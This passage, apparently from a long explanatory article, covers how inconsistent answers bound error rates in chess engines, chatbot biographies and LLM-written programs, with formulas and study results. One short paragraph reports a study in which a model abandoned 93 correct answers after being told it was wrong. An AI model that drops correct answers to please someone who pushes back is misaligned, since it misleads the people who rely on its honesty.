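| Forced move | 400,000 from games | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 from games | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

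At the lowest threshold, Leela's inconsistency rates differ fiftyfold across tests, even with the same settings. The synthetic boards don't fully explain this, because the recommended-move and mirroring tests both use real games and their rates still differ by a factor of almost 50. A tester who had tried only mirroring would have concluded that Leela was almost perfectly consistent.

The order changes when we convert the rates into lower bounds on the share of evaluations that are off by more than 0.025. If no position appears in two pairs, the bound is 0.2% for mirroring and about 3% for forced moves. Each synthetic board has eight evaluations if the seven transformations are all different, and one bad evaluation among the eight is enough to produce a large difference. The 20.2% rate for synthetic boards therefore gives a bound of only about 2.5%, which is lower than the bound for forced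 moves. Recommended moves would give almost 10%, but some of the differences at this threshold may be legitimate drift.

Most of the proven errors are small, but the few large ones are easy to recognise. About 180 of the synthetic boards had evaluations more than 0.5 apart. In Fluri and colleagues' printed examples, rotating or mirroring a position changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

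More search reduces inconsistency, but slowly. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, cut recommended-move differences above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5% and those above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%.

Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish 15.1, another superhuman engine, with enough search to match Leela's playing strength. Its evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of mirrored positions but only 7.5% of transformed boards. Mirroring had found the fewest failures in Leela but was among the most productive rules for Stockfish. The sizes of the differences can't be compared between the engines, because Stockfish reports a win as certain once its winning probability is high enough, whereas Leela does so only after finding a forced checkmate. This doesn't affect the order of the rules within each engine, so a rule that finds few failures in one engine may find many in another.

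Engines of equal strength can also differ in consistency. Stockfish's older evaluation function, written by human experts, needs about 4.1 million nodes to play as well as the neural version does with 81,000. With 4.1 million nodes, it broke the board-transformation rule in 3.7% of cases, half the neural version's rate. With 81,000 nodes, it broke the rule in 25.9% of cases.

### Looking for bad positions on purpose

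Random sampling finds rare failures inefficiently, so Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scores each by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It keeps the boards with the largest changes, swaps pieces between pairs of them, alters each one slightly and repeats this for up to 20 generations before starting over. They stopped after 50,000 boards and compared the results with those from 50,000 random boards, with Leela limited to 1,600 nodes in both cases.

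| Difference in evaluation | Random boards | Genetic search, first run |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The search found up to nine times as many large failures, but that ratio is imprecise because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five boards. In two further runs, 0.2% and 0.08% of the differences exceeded 0.75.

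Each failure the search found proves an error just as well as one found by chance, because the d/2 argument doesn't depend on how the tester found the position. The share of failures among random boards estimates how often Leela fails on boards generated that way. But the share among searched boards doesn't estimate how common failures are anywhere, because it depends on how the algorithm breeds the boards and how long it runs. Nor is it a safe upper limit, since the search found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling did. The confidence limits for random samples don't apply to the searched boards, because those boards descend from one another.

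A search can still find errors that a random sample misses. None of the 50,000 random boards produced a difference above 1, which by the usual calculation gives 95% confidence that such boards make up less than about 0.006% of the pool. The second genetic run found one, which is consistent with such boards being very rare. The search is more informative about whether an opponent could exploit the engine. Estimating how the engine does on ordinary positions requires a random sample of those positions, and the random boards here were not ordinary, because positions with eight pieces and no pawns seldom occur in play.

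### Later tests of Stockfish

These results date from 2023 and cover engine versions of that time. *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (Méndez et al., 2023) applied similar rules to Stockfish 15 and also found many violations. The engine could look only ten half-moves ahead, and the test set included random positions and checkmate problems. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi et al., 2025) reproduced the violations and then varied the conditions.

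Searching 20 half-moves ahead made mirroring violations somewhat more common on the original test set but much less common on positions from real games. Among 21,000 positions from the chess site Lichess, almost no left-right reflections broke the rule once Martin and colleagues set the tolerated difference above 30 centipawns (0.3 pawns). They also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and for every position they found a depth beyond which the violations stopped.

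They traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers its moves. Transforming the board changes this order, which affects which lines the engine abandons early. When they forced the order to match, over 95% of the differences on random positions at depth ten disappeared, as did about two thirds of those on Lichess positions. They call the behaviour a feature and not a bug, because a permanent fix would slow the engine without making it play better.

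That is a reasonable verdict on the code, but it doesn't affect the bound, because a program that works as designed can still return a wrong number. The replication does show that a violation rate applies to one search depth and one set of positions, and is little evidence of how the engine behaves in general.

Language models do much worse at this task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pairs of pawnless positions that differed by a half-turn. Each model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal instead of giving a contradictory evaluation. Nearly half the original positions allowed castling and the rotated ones did not, so Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that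 Stockfish rated within 80 centipawns of each other. If the correct values are equally close, a difference of 300 centipawns means that at least one of the model's two evaluations is wrong by at least 110.

### Positions with a known answer

Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces and stored it in *endgame tablebases*. Researchers can check an engine's ratings against these tablebases, but they don't cover the synthetic boards of Fluri and colleagues, which have eight pieces.

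Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked Leela's moves against tablebases for three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With a strong network and 400 simulated continuations per move, Leela made no mistakes with three pieces. With a king and a pawn on each side, it made 423 mistakes in 4.7 million positions, about one in 11,000. Mistakes are far more common without search. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested Leela on endgames with three to five pieces, using the same release as Fluri and colleagues. Its network alone chose a wrong move in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones.

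These rates count wrong moves, and an engine can misjudge a position badly and still choose a good move, so we can't subtract the inconsistency bound from them to get the gap. But a consistency check might miss large errors. In one mistake that Haque and colleagues describe, Leela's network valued a king move at 0.91, close to a certain win, when the move leads only to a draw, so the evaluation was off by 0.91. To prove an error of that size without the tablebase, a tester would need two evaluations more than 1.8 apart on a scale that is only 2 wide. As future work, Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether Leela decides consistently on symmetric endgames, which would let a tester measure violations and actual mistakes on the same positions.

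## Contradictory sentences in text written by chatbots

A chatbot that writes a short biography makes dozens of factual claims but usually makes each of them only once, so there is nothing to compare. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) therefore had the model write its sentences a second time without seeing the first version. Four chatbots each wrote three descriptions of each of 30 people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia. Human annotators then checked the contradictory sentences against online sources, which shows how often both sentences in a contradiction are wrong rather than just one.

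### How the second sentence is made

One description, of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, opened with a sentence about his field. ChatGPT then wrote that he was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. A small extraction program reduces such a sentence to one or more *triples*, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, here "he", "was born" and the date. The researchers delete the object and ask the model to fill the gap by writing the next sentence of the description. The prompt includes Freeman's name and the text before the original sentence, but not the sentence itself. ChatGPT responded that he was born in 1960. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both sentences are false.

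The gap keeps the second sentence on the same point as the first but still allows it to contradict the first. With this method, ChatGPT contradicted 17.7% of its sentences. The figure fell to 5.1% when the researchers only asked ChatGPT to continue the description, because the new sentence was often about something else. It fell to 0.2% when they showed ChatGPT the original sentence and asked for a rephrasing, because a rephrasing repeats the claim.

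The contradictions don't seem to come mainly from chance in how the model picks words. The researchers generated the original text at a *temperature* of 1, a setting that lets the model pick less likely words, and the second sentence at 0, which makes it pick the most likely ones. Contradictions were about as common when they generated both at 0.

### How a model judges contradiction

Two sentences can differ without contradicting each other. If the triple is about a book that a novelist wrote, the model can name a different title each time and be right both times. A sound consistency check therefore requires that both sentences can be true together, and someone has to judge whether they can.

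Mündler and colleagues used a second model call to detect contradictions. This judge receives the subject's name, the preceding text and the two sentences, and explains whether the sentences contradict each other. A follow-up message then asks for a yes or no. When ChatGPT judged its own text this way, it found 83.2% of the real contradictions, compared with 65.4% when it was asked for a yes or no straight away. The judge's *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that really are contradictory, was 84.2%.

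Contradictions that the judge misses only lower the bound, but false alarms can make it too high. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, mostly erred by missing contradictions. It found only a quarter of those in ChatGPT's text, but 90% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. For example, it missed the contradiction between being born in Nebraska and being born in California, partly because both are American states.

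Judges' detection rates vary just as much on other material. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), GPT-4o detected contradictions among the stated positions of objects on a fictional map in 15% of cases, while o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, detected them in 99%.

### One contradiction, often two errors

The 17.7% comes from the human annotators, so it needs no correction for the judge's mistakes. If every sentence has one partner, 1,000 sentences and their 1,000 partners contain 177 contradictions, so at least 177 of the 2,000 sentences, or 8.85%, are false.

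The annotators marked both sentences as false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. This share is w in the formula for free-form answers, and it adds about 112 errors to the count of one per contradiction. The contradictions therefore contain 289 false sentences, or 14.4% of the total. A tester without access to the facts could claim only 8.85%.

But the 17.7% is the share of sentences with at least one contradiction, while the 63.1% is a share of contradictions. A sentence contains 1.6 triples on average, so 1,000 sentences have about 1,600 partners. If a sentence contradicts two of its partners, it may be the only false one of the three. The contradictions therefore still prove only 177 errors, now among 2,600 sentences, which is 6.8%. The 8.85% is correct if the tester keeps one partner per sentence and chooses a contradictory one wherever there is one. For the 14.4% to be correct, the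 63.1% must also hold for these pairs.

The 63.1% may be too high. The annotators counted a sentence as false unless they found online text to support it, and for 35.2% of the contradictions they found nothing that could settle the matter. For example, Llama 2 wrote that a German prince was known for his conservative views and then that he was known for his liberal policies. Under the annotators' rule, both sentences in such a pair count as false, although one may be true. If the 63.1% includes all of these pairs, only 27.9% of the contradictions contain two sentences known to be false, and the 14.4% drops to 11.3%.

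These rates cover both versions of each sentence, but a reader sees only the first. The contradictions alone don't prove any errors in the first version, since the false sentence could always be the second. If both sentences are false in 63.1% of the contradicted cases, as annotated, then between about 11% and 17.7% of ChatGPT's original sentences are both false and contradicted. This range excludes original sentences that are false but uncontradicted.

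### Correcting for false alarms

The inconsistency rate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the error rate if the judge sees contradictions where there are none, or if rewording a question changes its meaning. For code, an ambiguous programming task can also remove this guarantee. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives annotators a strict definition of contradiction. The two claims must concern the same thing, under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measure, and the response must not have withdrawn either. The example of the German prince might not meet this definition, because a man can hold conservative views and still pursue some liberal policies.

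If the tester knows the judge's precision, the correction is simple. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 separate pairs and its precision is 80%. About 80 of the contradictions are real, so they prove about 80 errors in 2,000 answers, or 4% instead of 5%. With precision π, the bound becomes

e ≥ πv/2.

The tester can estimate π only by having people label some of the flagged pairs, and a small sample leaves the estimate uncertain. If the 80% came from 50 labelled pairs, 40 of them real, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 68%, so a cautious tester would claim 3.4%.

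Mündler and colleagues applied this correction when they tested short answers to 1,500 factual questions. The judge flagged contradictions, and the researchers checked every flagged pair by hand. In half of the tests, the models could also use retrieved text. The last column below assumes one pair per answer.

| Model | Retrieved text | Answers flagged | Precision | Corrected share | Proven error rate |
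|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | no | 18.2% | 83.2% | 15.1% | 7.6% |
| ChatGPT | yes | 12.7% | 83.8% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | no | 38.0% | 79.6% | 30.2% | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | yes | 21.5% | 74.2% | 16.0% | 8.0% |

Precision measured on one set of pairs may not hold for another. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real contradictions and wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are contradictory, it flags 80 real ones and 18 others, so its precision is 82%. If only ten are contradictory, it flags eight real ones and about 20 others, and its precision drops to 29%. A tester who assumed 82% would claim 23 contradictions when there are only ten. In the rephrasing test, where there were hardly any contradictions, only a third of the flagged pairs were real contradictions.

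Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that avoids this problem. They wrote it for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but it works for contradictions too. Let f be the share of pairs flagged, r the share of real contradictions that the judge catches, and a the share of other pairs that it wrongly flags. The estimated share of contradictory pairs is

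(f − a)/(r − a).

In the second case above, f is 2.8%, and the formula gives the correct 1%. People still have to label pairs of both kinds to measure r and a, and a bound should use the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval. The formula also assumes that r and a are the same for the labelled pairs and the new ones, which may be false if different chatbots wrote them. Mündler and colleagues found that GPT-4 caught 82.1% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text but only 65.7% of those in its own, which were often subtler.

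For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from Wikipedia and had a model search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The model flagged 44 facts, or 6.3%, but people confirmed only 23. The paper therefore reports that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another one, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. This figure isn't a lower bound on the share of facts that are wrong, because the error may lie in the other fact, and one wrong fact can contradict many right ones.

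### Measurements on newer models

The 2023 figures describe models that are now long out of date. GPT-4 contradicted 15.7% of its sentences in the same test, only slightly fewer than ChatGPT, but we can't extrapolate from that to systems several generations later. Researchers have counted contradictions in newer models, but in other situations, and no comparable figure seems to exist for current models.

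Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) made the closest measurement in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*. They asked models about patients' hospital notes, split each explanation into single claims and had another model compare every pair of claims. About 0.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's claims and 0.5% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's contradicted another claim in the same explanation. These rates are far below 17.7%, but the models had the patient's notes and could see their earlier claims as they wrote the later ones. Neither was true when the second sentences in the 2023 test were written. The model that compared the claims was also less reliable at judging contradictions than the other faults it looked for.

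In the clinical tests, when Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, worked alone, 1.1% of the claims in its explanations contradicted another claim. That share hardly changed when several copies of the model worked on the answers together, but 4.2% of their claims contradicted the patient's notes. Comparing the claims with each other would have missed most of those errors.

Contradictions in fiction are even less useful for estimating factual error rates, because a made-up character has no true eye colour for a story to get wrong. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words in long stories by GPT-5 and 0.520 in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automatic checker used had a precision of 88% on stories with planted contradictions but caught only 55% of them, so the real rates are probably higher.

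*Certainty robustness* (2026) provoked contradictions by telling models "You are wrong!" after they answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 correct answers and corrected 11 wrong ones. Each of these 104 reversals includes one wrong answer, but the reversal rate depends on the pressure, so it is weak evidence of how often the model contradicts itself when nobody objects.

### False sentences that repeat

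Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that models can also repeat the same false claim. The contradiction rates they measured don't include these cases, but two later studies give some idea of how common they are.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small open models for each fact twice, once on its own and once as part of a five-part question. For roughly three quarters of the facts, a model was either right both times or wrong both times, and every model was wrong both times more often than it was right both times. The weakest model was wrong both times on more than 60% of the facts. The facts with one right answer and one wrong would by themselves prove an error rate of only 11% to 14%. When both answers are wrong, comparing them exposes an error only if they differ, and the researchers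 did not record how often the wrong answers differed.

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues asked models each question 16 times and separated the wrong answers that never changed from those that varied. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many unchanging ones or slightly more. If this holds more widely, contradictions will reveal a smaller share of errors as models improve. They tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but stronger models can also repeat their errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models, including GPT-5, made only a few mistakes on an official law school admission test and repeated each one in all five attempts.

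## Programs written for one task that behave differently

A tester can check whether two programs behave differently by running both on the same input and comparing the outputs. Deciding whether two sentences contradict each other takes a judge, and judges make mistakes. Suppose a model writes several programs to decide whether a year is a leap year. Some check only whether the year is divisible by four, while the others also exclude century years that aren't divisible by 400. The programs all give the same answers for 2023 and 2024 but not for 1900, so at least one of them is wrong about 1900.

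Here the linked questions are identical. The model answers from scratch each time, and the relation is that its answers must match. This relation is sound if the task has exactly one correct output for each input.

### The incoherence theorem

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, state the bound as a theorem about probabilities. For a given task, the *pointwise error*, E, is the chance that a program sampled from the model gives the wrong output on a random input. The *pointwise incoherence*, I, is the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on the same random input. Measuring E requires a correct program to compare with, while measuring I requires only the model's programs and a supply of inputs. The theorem is

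I ≤ 2E.

To prove this, we draw two programs and an input. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs is wrong on that input. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. Each program is wrong with chance E, so the chance that the outputs differ is at most 2E.

Turned around, this gives E ≥ I/2, which is the bound v/2 for separate pairs with probabilities in place of counts.

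Pointwise error can be low even if every program is faulty. A leap-year program that checks only for divisibility by four gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400. If a model always wrote that program, its pointwise error over random years would be 0.75%, but none of its programs would be correct. Valentin and colleagues prove the same inequality for whole programs, where a program counts as wrong if it fails on any input and two programs count as different if they differ on any input. They measured the pointwise version because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

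### Sharper bounds from the same samples

Adding the two chances of error counts the cases in which both programs are wrong twice. Correcting for this gives a slightly better bound. Fix one input and let e be the chance that a sampled program is wrong on it. Because the samples are independent, both programs are right with chance (1 − e)², and if both are right, they agree. So they differ with chance at most 1 − (1 − e)², which is 2e − e². The average of e² over all inputs is at least the square of the average of e, so

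I ≤ 2E − E², or equivalently E ≥ 1 − √(1 − I).

When the incoherence I is small, the improved formula gives almost the same bound as I/2. For an incoherence of 12%, it implies that the error is at least 6.2%, instead of 6.0%. If two sampled programs never agree, the improved formula implies that practically all outputs are wrong, while I/2 implies only that at least half are.

The best bound uses the share of the most common output. At most one output is correct for each input, and it can't be more common than the most common one. If M is the share of the most common output, averaged over inputs, then

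E ≥ 1 − M.

This is the repair distance again, as a share of all the answers, so no argument from the same outputs can prove more.

Suppose 70% of a model's programs correctly say that 1900 was not a leap year and 30% say it was. Two sampled programs disagree about 1900 with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Half of that gives a lower bound of 21% on the error rate, the square-root formula gives 23.8%, and subtracting the share of the most common output from 100% gives 30%, which is the actual error rate. If 70% of the programs were wrong instead, all three bounds would stay the same, but the error rate would be 70%.

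The incoherence I also limits how large the best bound, 1 − M, can be. Whatever the first program outputs, the second matches it with probability at most M, so the two differ with probability at least 1 − M. Therefore 1 − M lies between I/2 and I.

### One yes/no question asked many times

The same reasoning applies when a tester puts one yes/no question to a model repeatedly. If the model answers yes with probability p, the less common answer has probability min(p, 1 − p). Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, calls this the self-consistency error, the chance that a response differs from the model's most common answer. It is also the smallest error rate the model could have on that question, because the error rate is 1 − p if yes is correct and p if no is correct. For questions with more than two possible answers, Nowak instead uses one minus the probability of the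 most common answer, which is 1 − M for a single question.

The tester doesn't know p exactly, so they ask n times, count k yeses and estimate the self-consistency error as the smaller of k/n and 1 − k/n. This *plug-in estimate* is too low on average. For example, if p is one half, the self-consistency error is 50%. With ten calls, the estimate is 50% only if the answers split five-five, which happens about a quarter of the time. Every other split gives a lower estimate, so the errors can't cancel out, and the average estimate is about 38%.

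Nowak proves that the shortfall is at most √(1/(2πn)), which is 12.6 percentage points for ten calls and 4.0 for a hundred. It is largest when p is one half and almost disappears when one answer is much more common than the other. Nowak also proves a limit on the estimate's squared error. For a fixed total number of calls, this limit is smallest when the number of questions and the number of calls per question both grow with the square root of the total. With 1,000 calls, that means about 20 questions asked 50 times each.

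An estimate that is too low on average is suitable as a lower bound, but any single estimate can still be too high. For example, a model that answers yes 10% of the time will sometimes say yes in three out of ten samples, so a claim about its future answers needs a confidence limit.

### Sixteen models on two benchmarks

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, on short Python tasks. They used the 164 tasks in HumanEval and the 426 hand-verified tasks in MBPP. Each task has a description, a reference program and a few test inputs.

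Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. A *fuzzer*, a tool that generates test inputs automatically, then produced 1,000 inputs per task by altering the benchmark's own inputs, for example by adding 10 to a number or swapping two elements of a list. The researchers estimated the incoherence by picking two of the ten programs at random for each input and comparing their outputs. They estimated the error by picking one program for each input and comparing its output with the reference program's.

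| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Mean incoherence | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Proven error (half the incoherence) | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Detection rate | 69% | 66% |
| Mean error on tasks with no disagreement | 18.7% | 4.7% |

On MBPP, the disagreements prove a fifth of the error. On HumanEval, they prove just over a quarter.

A better calculation raises these figures only a little. The formula lets the software pick the same program twice, which happens one time in ten and makes the estimated incoherence about 10% too low. Correcting this raises the proven error on MBPP from 6.0% to 6.7%. The bound based on the most common output might be higher, but it can't exceed the 12.0% incoherence. So at least three fifths of the error on MBPP would remain unproven no matter how a tester compared these outputs.

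The detection rate is the share of tasks with at least one observed error on which the programs also disagreed at least once. It is much higher than a fifth because one disagreement in 1,000 comparisons is enough to flag a task, though it adds only 0.05% to the proven error for that task. The paper's abstract describes the result as identifying about two thirds of incorrect programs, but the rate counts tasks.

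Agreement is still some evidence of correctness, though programs that agree can be wrong. On MBPP tasks where the tests found no disagreement, the mean error was 18.7%, compared with 30.1% over all tasks.

The models differ widely in how much of their error the disagreements prove. The extended version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), lists the results for each one. These are five of them on MBPP:

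| Model | Mean error | Proven error | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6% | 5.9% | 74% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.9% | 2.3% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 5.6% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.8% | 3.4% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 14.9% | 94% |

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o had almost the same error rate, but the lower bound from disagreements between programs is about two and a half times as high for GPT-4o. Claude's programs were more alike, including when they were wrong. The lower bound is over a third of the error rate for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, and about a twelfth for Claude 4 Sonnet.

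### More programs and more inputs

A tester can try to expose more errors by sampling more programs or by running the same programs on more inputs. Valentin and colleagues tried both with GPT-4o. Sampling more programs helped most at the start:

| Programs per task | Detection rate on MBPP | Detection rate on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
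| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Increasing the number of programs per task from two to ten added 32 points on MBPP, and increasing it from ten to fifty added nine more. The cost of the MBPP programs rose from under $2 with two per task to $44 with fifty.

Sampling more programs helps when the model sometimes writes one that behaves differently but the first few samples miss it. Suppose 10% of a model's programs for a task behave in one way and 90% in another. Two samples include both behaviours 18% of the time, ten samples do so 65% of the time, and fifty almost always do. The largest possible lower bound on the error rate also rises, from one wrong output in two with two samples to 49 in 50 with fifty. But if the model writes the same faulty program every time, more samples will not reveal the fault. The detection rate therefore levels off once the samples have caught most of the tasks on which the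 programs' behaviour varies.

Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 helped much less, lifting the detection rate from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval. Extra inputs can reveal only differences that already exist among the ten programs. If all ten check only whether a year is divisible by four, they will agree on every year. Extra inputs can also expose errors on tasks that had seemed free of them, and these tasks then enter the calculation of the detection rate.

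Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%, because a higher temperature makes the model's programs more varied. It may also change how often the programs are wrong, so a bound measured at a temperature of 1 doesn't apply to a model that people use at 0.2.

Finding no disagreement puts an upper bound on the incoherence but, as with question pairs, not on the error. To show with 95% confidence that the incoherence is at most 1%, a tester needs 299 comparisons without a difference, each with two newly sampled programs and a new input, for a total of 598 programs. Making all the comparisons among the same ten programs requires sampling far fewer programs, but the bound then applies only to those ten.

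### The chance that the next probe reveals something new

A tester who has stopped finding disagreements has to decide whether to continue. Software testers face the same decision when a fuzzer has run for days without crashing a program. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how much of the wildlife in a forest they have yet to see. The tester sorts the inputs into kinds, for example by the path each one takes through the code, and counts the kinds that have turned up exactly once. If n inputs include f₁ such kinds, the chance that the next input is of a new kind is about

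f₁/n.

This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. If we set aside one of the n inputs at random, the chance that none of the others is of the same kind is f₁/n. A fresh input is in nearly the same position as the one set aside, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about f₁/n.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had turned up exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had turned up exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide to this chance, because it also fell, from 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark to 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. The fuzzer had found no crash,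 so any input that caused one would have been of a new kind, and the chance of a crash on the next input was no higher than the chance that the input would be of a new kind.

The same calculation works for sampled programs. If eight of ten programs behave alike and the other two each behave in a way of their own, the chance that an eleventh will behave in a new way is about 20%. But if all ten behave alike, the estimate is zero, which is too confident. A behaviour that the model produces 10% of the time will be missing from ten samples about 35% of the time. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the expected squared error of the estimate is about 0.61/n in the worst case. That corresponds to a typical miss of 25 percentage points with ten samples and 2.5 with a thousand. The method therefore suits the 1,000 inputs better than the ten programs. (For inputs, the tester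 could sort by which of the ten programs agree with each other.)

Böhme limits the guarantee to inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the check can recognise. The check on the image library recognised only memory errors, so a picture decoded in the wrong colours would have passed. A check for disagreement among a model's programs likewise misses any error that they all share. The tester has already seen that error many times and counted it as agreement, so the estimate of unseen behaviour doesn't include it. A Good–Turing estimate near zero is a good reason to stop sampling, but it doesn't show that few errors remain.

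### Tasks with more than one correct program

Valentin and colleagues write that detecting errors by incoherence "never produces false positives". This follows from the theorem, which assumes that each task has one correct behaviour. Their experiment couldn't have tested that assumption, because it counted any output that differed from the reference program's as wrong. If two programs differed, at least one of them had to be counted as wrong, however vague the task description was.

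Outside a benchmark, a description may allow several behaviours. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call a task ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations that require different outputs for some input. One example, adapted from a HumanEval task, asks for a program that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program that fits this description could drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 5, or keep the first copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Yang and colleagues wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 tasks and found that models often produced incompatible programs for the same version.

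When two programs written for the same task behave differently and the user had one behaviour in mind, at least one program fails to do what the user wanted. The lower bound holds for failures of this kind, although the fault may lie in the task description rather than the model. If the user never considered the point and would accept either program, the disagreement doesn't show an error.

*ClarifyGPT* (2023) instead treats disagreement between programs as a sign that the task description is ambiguous. It samples several programs for a task, runs them on test inputs and asks the user a clarifying question if any outputs differ. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the description is ambiguous or a program is wrong, since a model can write a faulty program even for a clear task.

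Programs written from an ambiguous description can all behave the same way and still be wrong. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that asks for the removal of "repeating" connections from a network. An example in the description shows that a connection should be removed entirely if it occurs more than once, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first copy. Because the programs agree, their inconsistency rate gives a lower bound of zero, although the actual error rate is 100%.

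In another example, the task is to swap upper and lower case in a text and replace the vowels. The same model wrote correct programs only 10% of the time. The other 90% of programs all wrongly swapped the case of consonants only. Since 90% of the programs behave the same way, the samples prove only that at least 10% are wrong, when the actual error rate is 90%.

Well-known benchmarks also contain unclear wording. A tool that Jia and colleagues built changed 24% of the task descriptions in extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, using only the examples already in those descriptions. This raised the overall share of correct programs by 4.3 percentage points. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference programs wrong. Part of the gap they measured may therefore come from flaws in the benchmark, since ten programs that agree with each other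 but not with the reference might all be following a reasonable interpretation of the task.

Fuzzing can create a similar problem even when the task is clear. The fuzzer's changes preserve an input's type but not always its meaning. For example, subtracting 10 can turn a positive whole number into a negative one, which has no correct output if the task is only about positive numbers. To get a valid bound, a tester has to discard such inputs or correct for them, as with a chatbot judge's false alarms.

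### Ranking models without an answer key

Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models twice, once by the share of tasks on which the reference program exposed an error and once by the share on which the model's programs disagreed. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. They conclude that checking whether a model's programs disagree can reliably replace testing them against correct programs.

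There is strong evidence for using incoherence to rank models like these by error. The evidence doesn't support estimating a model's error from its incoherence, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. Halving every model's incoherence would leave the correlation at 0.92.

Agreement is also weaker for the size of the errors than for the number of tasks affected. The models' rankings by mean error and by mean incoherence, calculated from the figures in the extended version, have a correlation of 0.57 on MBPP and 0.88 on HumanEval. On MBPP, DeepSeek-V3 had the second-lowest mean error but the tenth-lowest mean incoherence, while Llama 4 Maverick had the eleventh-lowest mean error but the third-lowest mean incoherence.

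Even ranking models by inconsistency rate requires testing them all under the same conditions. The temperature results show that GPT-4o would look more reliable at 0.2 than at 1, only because its programs would disagree on fewer tasks. A model that always wrote the same program for a given task would rank first, no matter how many of its programs failed.

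## Probability forecasts that cannot all be right

Unlike a program's output, a forecast of 60% isn't simply right or wrong. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and she loses, 60% may still have been the best possible estimate. But if the model also gives a 60% chance that she won't win, the two forecasts can't both be good, because they should add up to 100%. To measure how much error this proves, the tester needs a score instead of a count of wrong answers.

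### Scoring a forecast

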